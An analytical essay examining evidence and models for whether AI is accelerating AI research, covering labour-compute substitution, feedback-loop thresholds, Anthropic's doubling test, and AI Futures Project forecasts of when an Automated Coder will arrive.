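Ryan Greenblatt has a rule of thumb for combining the two inputs, which Kwa used in his note on Anthropic:

$$\text{pace of progress} = (\text{labour acceleration})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in computing power})^{0.45}.$$

With computing power unchanged, Kwa's basic estimate of a 2.83x researcher uplift gives an R&D speedup of $2.83^{0.55}$, or 1.77x. A 2x speedup takes an uplift of about 3.5x, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

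However, Kwa says computing power triples every year, which multiplies the pace by about 1.6 even without help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, the pace under this rule would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help would account for a factor of only two. The rule doesn't allow for improvements getting harder to find.

Greenblatt's 2025 formula gives a lower figure. It uses 0.55 as the share of progress that comes from software research, not as an exponent. Because the formula counts larger training runs separately, a researcher uplift of 2.83x makes overall AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

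### Whether thought can replace experiments

The exponents and the form of the rule are both one person's judgement. The rule assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and computing power, so enough extra labour can always make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. It could plausibly be high, because researchers who think harder can design better experiments and try ideas on small models first, or low, because somebody eventually has to test the ideas at close to full size.

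Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to cheaper chips by using far more of them per employee, computing power and labour must be easy to substitute for each other. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. They then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments. The largest models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

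The table keeps Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, holds computing power fixed and varies only the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Pace with 2.83x labour | With 10x labour | With 100x labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| 1 (Greenblatt's rule) | 1.8x | 3.5x | 12.6x |
| 2.58 | 1.9x | 5.1x | 41x |

At the uplift Kwa estimates for 2026, the elasticity matters little unless it is close to zero. With a hundred times as much labour, which large numbers of automated researchers might supply, the speedup ranges from none to 41x depending on the elasticity. So the rule is reasonably safe for interpreting current figures but not for predicting what follows full automation.

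The data are not enough to show which row is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their headcounts include product and operations staff, and some of their salaries come from job advertisements and websites. They also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates the ratio of experiments to final training runs that year at nine to one. The error doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their low estimate could be badly wrong if it changed.

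Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest a cheap way to learn more. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

People disagree about how much AI must contribute to building its successors for the process to count as "recursive self-improvement". In a note for METR, two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* classify the definitions in use. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy count any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. Others require the feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark require AI to build its successors entirely by itself.

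Favaro and Clark's definition of recursive self-improvement for Anthropic is about autonomy and doesn't mention pace. The doubling of pace is part of a separate safety test. Woodhouse confused the two in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* (November 2026), writing that if Anthropic's pace had doubled, the company had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and define three others. AI research is *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, even if the company still employs people. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI is enough to make progress speed up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. An *intelligence explosion*, in their strict sense, means that AI capabilities become infinite in finite time.

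AI research could be automated without speeding up AI progress if improvements get harder to find faster than the automated researchers get better. On this model, I. J. Good was too confident in thinking that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

The strict kind of explosion also needs ever shorter development cycles, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose one generation of AI takes a year to build the next, which takes six months to build its successor, then three months, and so on. Infinitely many generations would fit into two years. But if training a model always takes at least a month, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Progress can still be faster than exponential, because each generation may improve on the last by a larger factor, but it never becomes infinite.

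### How strong the loop has to be

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this loop to sustain its own acceleration:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research response} \times \text{capability response} > 1.$$

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. "Effort" here combines people, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.
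- The capability response is the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. The relation between ECI scores and training computation puts it at about 6.5, assuming that better algorithms help in the same way as more computation.
- The research response is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it.

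The loop therefore sustains its acceleration if the research response is above $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The threshold is easier to understand if all outside inputs are assumed to stop growing. Research effort has had to triple every year to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling, because improvements get harder to find. AI would now have to supply all of that growth. Tripling efficiency in a year adds $6.5 \times \ln 3$, or about 7 ECI points, so those 7 points together have to triple research effort. If each point raises effort by 15%, compounded continuously, effort just about triples. At 9% per point, it grows by a factor of only about 1.9, and progress slows down.

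### Where the 9% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the research response since coding agents appeared at 9% per ECI point. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives $4^{1/16} = 1.09$, or 9% per point.

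The estimate combines one model's score with a survey about a different model. The fourfold gain is also self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. With Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x, each point of the score corresponds to a gain of about 6%. The 4x and 2.5x figures both describe human labour, while the threshold is for total research effort, including experiments. If labour counts for 0.55 of research effort, as in Greenblatt's rule, the gain per point is 5% with the 4x figure and 3% with the 2.5x figure.

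On the other hand, the condition depends on the value of the *latest* ECI point, and 9% is an average over 16 points, so it may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the value had risen steadily from zero, an average of 9% would put the latest point at about 17%, which is above the threshold, and an average of 3% would put it at about 6%. So even if the 9% were exactly right, it would not show that the loop is still too weak.

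The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The next table shows the threshold for each estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research response needed per ECI point |
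|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
| 2.5x | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3x | Pretraining (used in the paper) | 15% |
| 3.5x | All phases of training, lower estimate | 13% |
| 10x | All phases of training, higher estimate | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, 9% is already enough. ECI scores give some reason to doubt the tenfold figure. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, a capability response of 6.5 implies that the best score should rise by about 17 points a year, close to the 15 observed since 2024. Tenfold growth in efficiency implies about 25. This check is weak because estimates of training computation after 2024 are uncertain, but it favours the middle of the table.

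Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the research response from a company's spending. If a company buys its research inputs sensibly, the response equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI models, multiplied by a number for how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. They put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI models to reach the threshold.

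No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July that the part of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't give the starting level, so the share could now be 1% or 40%. The range of 0.15 to 0.3 is also old and comes from combining separate studies of different tasks.

Exchanging quality for quantity in this way may be wrong in principle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model. If no number of students could, an AI model that can do a new kind of research is worth more than any number of copies of its predecessor, and spending shares would understate the gain. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the whole calibration "very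 loose" and a first draft.

### Growth spurts and narrow gains

An acceleration can begin and then stop. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even making it infinitely efficient would only make training twice as efficient. While efficiency rose from 1x to 1.8x, an observer would see AI help growing rapidly and might expect that growth to continue. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think AI's uneven abilities are likely to cause them.

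Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Making a finished model run faster is also the kind of work AI probably helps with most, since the results are easy to check.

In a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, METR tested how quickly the gains run out when training NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that each 1% of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found their first improvements far more cheaply, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, but they fit what Cunningham calls an apple-picking model, in which agents quickly collect the easy improvements and then find little.

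Better algorithms may also be useful only with larger training runs. There is evidence that much past progress came from algorithms that help large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until the company has enough chips to exploit it, so even a large number of new algorithms from automated researchers would change little at first. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they were working with increasingly large runs. An AI told to make progress on a fixed number of chips might look for different algorithms.

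Progress could also stay narrow. The loop only needs AI to get better at finding algorithms, which could happen even if AI improves slowly at medicine, management and other work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in narrow abilities more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities. A narrow acceleration might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier work. Progress might not stay narrow, however, because a system that is only optimising benchmarks could discover something broadly useful, such as how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

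All these models treat AI research as if one organisation did it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when companies share improvements, the industry can have a self-amplifying loop even if no single company does. In that case, the loop might not show up even in perfect data from Anthropic. In the same model, rising difficulty ends a period of self-amplification, which is another way to get a growth spurt.

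### Loops that run through money and chips

Better AI also earns money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop and a technological one, in which research in each sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the research in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity (infinite growth) within six years.

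This sounds much more dramatic than Cunningham and colleagues' result, but the two papers are compatible, and the economist Basil Halperin co-wrote both. Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen once AI had completely taken over software research. The 9% figure is for AI that helps people who still do much of the work. Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This is the simulation's most doubtful assumption, because judgement seems to be the slowest part of research to automate.

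The strengths of the loops add up. At 9% a point, the software loop has a strength of just under 0.6, so the loops through money would have to contribute a little over 0.4 for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include those loops but don't estimate them, because there is little evidence of how much improvements in AI raise output. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

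The economic loop is clearly already running for individual AI companies, since their revenue has grown about threefold a year. But most of the money for chips comes from investors acting on their hopes for AI, and those hopes could change faster than the technology does. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

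Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each feedback loop alone would be enough to make AI progress accelerate at about 50% for software, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These odds are judgements with no published calculation behind them. The software loop matters most for forecasts of human-level AI within the next few years because it needs no new factories, but Forethought gives it the lowest odds.

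### The pace observed so far

A self-sustaining loop should eventually make a measure like the ECI rise faster and faster. The trend since 2024 is steeper than before, but it is still a straight line. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd asked whether Claude Mythos Preview marked another break in the trend. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. He also pointed out that the price of computing power might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

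METR's November study of Anthropic is the strongest evidence of a second break. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the researchers guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration they found, and were confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

Those numbers fit Greenblatt's rule quite well. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. Under the rule, this requires a researcher uplift of about 2.7x, which is between Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x and his basic calculation of 2.83x. Because Kwa used lines of code and METR used model scores and interviews, the agreement is some evidence for the rule, although all three inputs are rough. If the true acceleration was 1.4x, the figure METR got when it included other companies' models,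 the same arithmetic gives an uplift of only about 1.7x.

The study does not show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, and the condition is about what would happen if it stopped adding them. AI could make progress permanently 1.7 times as fast in a single step, then speed it up no further. To distinguish this from a loop that keeps getting stronger, METR would have to find in later studies that the pace was still rising, by more than the growth in people and computing power can explain. Mowshowitz thought some forecasters were too sensitive to the exact points on METR's graph, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own statements should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

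### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's early-warning threshold concerns a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI. Gains from buying more chips don't count. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company said that the acceleration was "well short of" such a doubling and that AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgement.

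The card also reported the staff survey, with its median of 4x. Under Greenblatt's rule, a true 4x would mean an R&D speedup of 2.1x, which is over the threshold. Anthropic therefore either discounted its employees' estimates heavily or believed that progress depends less on labour than Greenblatt thinks. Outsiders can't tell which, because, as Kwa notes, the company has not published its method. Test results in recent system cards are also mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

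In August the company still put the speedup below two, but Woodhouse reported that in November it acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. The threshold depends on how much of that doubling comes from AI, which is unclear from the company's wording.

Kwa thinks that even a well-measured doubling might come too late to serve as a warning. In his example of eightfold growth in computing power, AI research would already be going five times as fast when AI's own contribution reached 2x. The test also doesn't measure how strong the loop is. A company could pass it through a single large gain that leads to nothing further, or could have a self-sustaining loop while the total speedup was still only 1.3x. Tracking how much each new model adds to research productivity would help catch the second case.

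### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

In September, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating, though he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, later summarised its main arguments: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, each gain in ability adds less speed than the one before, and further progress needs exponentially more chips and money.

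Cunningham and colleagues estimate a research response of 9% against a threshold of 15%, so the loop would have to be only 1.7 times as strong. But their condition gives an answer close to Naam's if Kwa's 2.5x replaces the survey's 4x and labour counts for 0.55 of research effort. The research response is then about 3%, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong. Much of the disagreement over whether the loop is nearly strong enough or far too weak can therefore come from how much one trusts a staff survey and how much weight one gives to experiments.

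METR's report weakened the claim that nothing was accelerating, at least for Anthropic. The argument from diminishing returns is harder to answer. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also summarises, accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. They conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

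The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has recently excelled, because both contain many overlooked results that a persistent and capable searcher can find. In 2023, he writes, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The comparison is weakest on the computing power needed to test ideas. A mathematician can check a proof without training a model, but many ideas in AI research need a large experiment, and finding overlooked results is expensive if each attempt takes thousands of chips.

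Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. CSET warns that more data may not end this dispute, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same data as support for either view. Still, some figures would be hard for one side to explain. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. If AI's share of a company's advances rose sharply while the company's algorithmic efficiency grew no faster, Naam's argument from diminishing returns would look much stronger.

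## Turning a measured speedup into a forecast date

A speedup is measured at one moment, so to turn it into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast it is growing and how large it will be when the milestone arrives. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a method that uses only these three numbers. With Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates, the method gives May 2028 for the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers.

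### A date from three numbers

The method extrapolates coding uplift minus one. At an uplift of 1x AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the gain, which is 0.2 at 1.2x and 3 at 4x. Suppose the gain doubles every $d$ months. If uplift is $u$ now and the milestone needs $U$, then

$$\text{wait} = d \times \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The gain (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from mid-August 2026. The table gives the results for different inputs.

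| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
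| 1.2x | 8 months | 20x | 53 months | January 2031 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months | May 2027 |

The requirement matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x delays the Automated Coder by less than four months, because by then the gain is growing very quickly. The doubling time matters more, because the whole wait is proportional to it. The forecasts in the last two rows are almost four years apart, although somebody could defend every number used in them.

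The group's full model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve and eventually reaches 100%, so the doubling time gets shorter as the Automated Coder approaches. It also accounts for how AI's own help, hiring and the supply of chips change the pace of progress. Its results are still close to those of the simple formula when the milestone is far off.

### Where the numbers come from

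Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between several estimates. He treats 1.04x, the lower result of METR's second trial, as a rough lower bound because keen AI users tended to avoid the trial. He also considers Greenblatt's 1.7x for all research labour and the 4x from Anthropic's staff survey.

The full model gives 32x in the median case, which the group lowered to 20x because the model leaves out the option of using AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. A reader of the post asked how any speedup could show that a company can do without programmers. At an uplift of 20x, giving up AI would cut output to a twentieth, so the company would rather lose its engineers only if AI alone could produce more than that. Suppose one hundredth of the original coding work needs a person and the software is useless without it. By Amdahl's law, uplift could then approach 100x while AI alone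 produced nothing useful. Relying on the 20x therefore assumes that AI will by then do every kind of coding task at least passably.

The doubling time comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff. The median speedup reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 was 1.25x, and the geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was 4x. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold in about seven months, from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings of about two months each. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's model scores. In effect, the group treated Mythos Preview as the model expected a year after Sonnet 4.5. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.

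The surveys are not directly comparable. The September figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x is a different kind of average. The forum user wunan, in *wunan s shortform*, passed on figures from another Anthropic survey of heavy users, in which the median was 2x and the mean more than 3x. The gain (the speedup minus 1) is 1 by the median and more than 2 by the mean, so the choice of average alone can account for at least one doubling. However, heavy users probably gain more than most people, so surveying the same group twice might have shown an even steeper rise.

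Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says Anthropic never made clear what it meant by 4x, how much it believed the figure or how seriously it ran the survey. The post still describes surveys of employees, managers and leaders as one of the best available ways to measure these speedups, especially for models that the public can't use. Anthropic could fix most of these problems by publishing its questions and asking them again in later surveys.

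### What biased answers do to the level and the trend

The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains, but argues that this hardly affects the doubling time unless the overestimate has been growing significantly.

That is right for one kind of error. If staff always report three times their real gain, a reported 1.25x was really 1.08x and a reported 4x was really 2x. The real gain still grew twelvefold, as the reported gain did, so the doubling time is correct. But the level is wrong, and starting the formula from 4x instead of 2x gives a date about eight months too early.

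Other errors do change the trend. When uplift is close to 1x, a small mistake is a large fraction of the gain. If the true figure in September 2025 was 1.1x, not 1.25x, and 4x was correct, the gain grew thirtyfold, which is 4.9 doublings instead of 3.6. So a sceptic who thinks AI barely helped in 2025 but accepts the later figure should expect faster growth than the surveys suggest.

The overestimate may also have grown as the number of Cadillac tasks grew. Suppose a programmer spent half his time coding before AI. When AI goes from doubling his coding speed to multiplying it by five, his gain doubles once on old tasks, from 0.33 to 0.67, and twice on new tasks, from 0.5 to 2. If staff answer with their current work in mind, their reported gain will double twice as fast as their gain on the work they did before. The wording of Anthropic's question should limit this error in the 4x figure.

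The October figure of 12x fits the earlier trend surprisingly well. The gain (the multiplier minus one) rose from 3 to 11 in the seven months after the March survey, a doubling time of just under four months. But 12x is hard to believe as a starting level. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, it would put the Automated Coder only about four months away. And if AI had multiplied all research labour by 12, then under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and computing power, progress would be 3.9 times as fast, about twice what METR found.

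### Extending the time horizon

The group's older method extrapolates METR's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, less than half the figure for the period since 2019. A correction in March reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In April the AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, citing METR's new set of tasks and the results of new models.

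Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, and that AI counts as an Automated Coder when it can do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon would then have to double seven times. At 4.25 months per doubling, it would reach 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

Nobody knows which time horizon counts as automation. Until April, Kokotajlo required three years, which adds about seven months to the forecast date for a one-year horizon. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog proposed ten years at 80% reliability, since an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on engineering does about ten years of it. That would add 14 months. The same reader pointed out that an AI that reliably does a month's work in 20 minutes is already superhuman in one sense. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

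The starting point is uncertain too. METR said in May that its current tasks can't give reliable horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. For horizons of several weeks, they would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each task to find out how long it takes.

Even perfect measurements would depend on the kind of task. At 4.25 months per doubling, Greenblatt's twentyfold longer horizon on easily checked software projects puts those tasks 18 months ahead of METR's trend. In the same Redwood Research post, he estimated that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, which puts the company tasks four to seven months behind the trend. He wrote early in 2026 that this gap didn't seem to be growing rapidly. In November, Naam argued that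 the gap between real work and the forecasts was widening every month. A constant gap would delay the forecast date by a few months, but a widening gap would delay it much more, because the real doubling time would be longer than METR's tasks suggest.

### The critique of the 2025 model

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* also used time horizons. It allowed for a trend that had already sped up since 2024, for AI that speeds up research, and for doubling times that shrink. In the version with shrinking doubling times, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The reasoning is that an AI that can plan and correct a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one.

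In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting length. On such a curve, reaching a 2,000-hour horizon takes about 31 months from one hour and 37 from one minute. Starting with a horizon sixty times shorter would therefore delay automation by less than seven months, compared with 27 months if every doubling took 4.5 months.

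This is a strong objection because it means the date depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on measurements of present ability. titotal also complained that the curve, extended backwards, fitted the horizons of older models badly.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that titotal had found some mistakes, promised to fix most of them and awarded a $500 bounty. He didn't think they overturned the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. His own median had been 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to have faults he didn't know about. He wrote in the AI Futures Project's August update that he was glad he had adjusted for this. The group now gives coding uplift more weight than time horizons, partly because the exact shape of the curve matters less for uplift.

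### Extending revenue

The third method uses the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain in ECI, which usually takes about a year. The group expects growth to slow, and takes five- to sevenfold a year as its central range for the current rate. It then guesses the yearly revenue of a company that has just built an Automated Coder.

That guess is weaker than the ones about uplift or time horizon. An AI company could earn a great deal from products unrelated to programming, or could keep its best coding model to itself and earn nothing from it. At the assumed growth rates, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on the company's profit margins and on how much computing power it uses to serve customers, and the method includes neither. The method's main advantage is that customers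 pay for results, so revenue is harder to inflate than a staff survey.

### Whether the methods agree independently

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates, which the group calculated afterwards. He took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

It is a weak reason because each method contains at least one input that no measurement settles, such as 20x, one working year or a level of revenue. The same person chose all three while holding a view about when the Automated Coder would arrive. That view could have influenced his choices even if he didn't calculate the dates they implied, since somebody who expects automation in 2028 will tend to find 20x more reasonable than 200x. The group acknowledges in a footnote that its members may have been subconsciously biased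 in this way. It also discloses that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

The methods also share evidence. All three options in the full model use the same forecast of how fast AI's general ability will grow, so an error in that forecast moves all three dates in the same direction. A single strong model, such as Mythos Preview, raises the measured horizon, staff survey results and the company's revenue. If the three dates then move together, the shifts have the same cause and don't independently confirm one another.

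The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other, which isn't trivial. To test more than that, the group could ask a different person to set the inputs for each method and record them before anyone sees a date.

### Counting AI's help twice

Suppose a forecaster named Finn sees the time horizon doubling every four months. He believes that AI already makes progress 1.25 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so without AI a doubling would take five months. He expects this speedup to rise to 2x. The doubling time should then fall to $5/2$, or 2.5 months. If he divides the observed four months by two instead, he gets two months, because he has counted the present 1.25x both in the trend and in his adjustment. The correct rule is

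$$\text{future pace} = \text{pace observed today} \times \frac{\text{future speedup}}{\text{speedup today}}.$$

Over seven doublings the mistake brings the date forward from 17.5 months to 14.

The AI Futures Project found an error close to this one in its own model and corrected it in August. The old version assumed that AI had not yet sped up progress, so it underestimated how much effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) each observed gain in ability had required. When the model then simulated progress with AI help, effective compute grew faster, and the forecast date for the Automated Coder was too early.

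A forecaster could make the same mistake with METR's finding. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of METR's report, the scores of Anthropic's models went from rising about 15 points a year to about 29. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time corresponds to 6.25 points at the old rate. If uplift depends on the score, those 6.25 points take 2.6 months at the new rate, and his formula gives July 2027 instead of May 2028. Dividing again by the 1.7x speedup that AI seems to have caused would be wrong, since the 29 points already include it. Even the first adjustment may be too large, because the colleagues who influenced his five-month estimate had already seen the faster progress of early 2026.

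A forecaster can also extend a recent trend at a constant rate without adjusting for AI's help. That includes the help AI gives now but not future increases. Which mistake is worse depends on how much the speedup changes before the milestone.

### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The group has changed its forecast repeatedly since April 2025, and its reasons are more informative than the dates.

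| Forecast | Result | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in December 2028 (model), 2030 (Lifland) | First published model |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the first model | Smaller speedups from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in the time horizon, and a lower requirement |
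| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue methods added, older methods corrected |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the December delay in the forecast largely to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Journalists reported the new forecast as a reprieve. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, relying on The Guardian, gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. But the delay of "3 to 5 years" is the difference between two models' forecasts, and Lifland had never fully believed the first model. His own median moved by only about two years, to early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was still late 2029.

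By a rough calculation, about two fifths of the April revision came from Kokotajlo's decision to require less rather than from new measurements. Going from a 16-hour horizon to three working years takes 8.5 doublings, or 47 months at 5.5 months each. The faster doubling time cuts this to 36 months, and lowering the requirement to one year cuts it to 30. Together they explain a change of about 17 months, close to the year and a half by which his median moved.

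In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead also adjusted the model's output by hand. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes and for the possibility that a shortage of good training data slows progress. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### Comparing events with AI 2027

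Kokotajlo's one-month adjustment came from another method, which is to check how closely events are following *AI 2027*. In August the group estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If the scenario reaches an Automated Coder at the start of 2027 and the clock starts in April 2025, then

$$\text{date} = 2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{\text{relative pace}}.$$

A pace of 75% gives mid-2027. The range of 70% to 90% gives dates from March to October 2027, and Kokotajlo noted that 60% would give early 2028.

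The precision is misleading, because the relative pace is an average over measures as different as benchmark scores, revenue and public interest in AI. The scenario was furthest off on public interest, which has little effect on how fast AI improves. Since its previous grading, which gave 65%, the group had also dropped some older predictions and changed how it estimated AI's contribution to research, so part of the rise may come from these changes. The averages also leave out some events that the scenario predicted, such as China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which the group saw no sign of.

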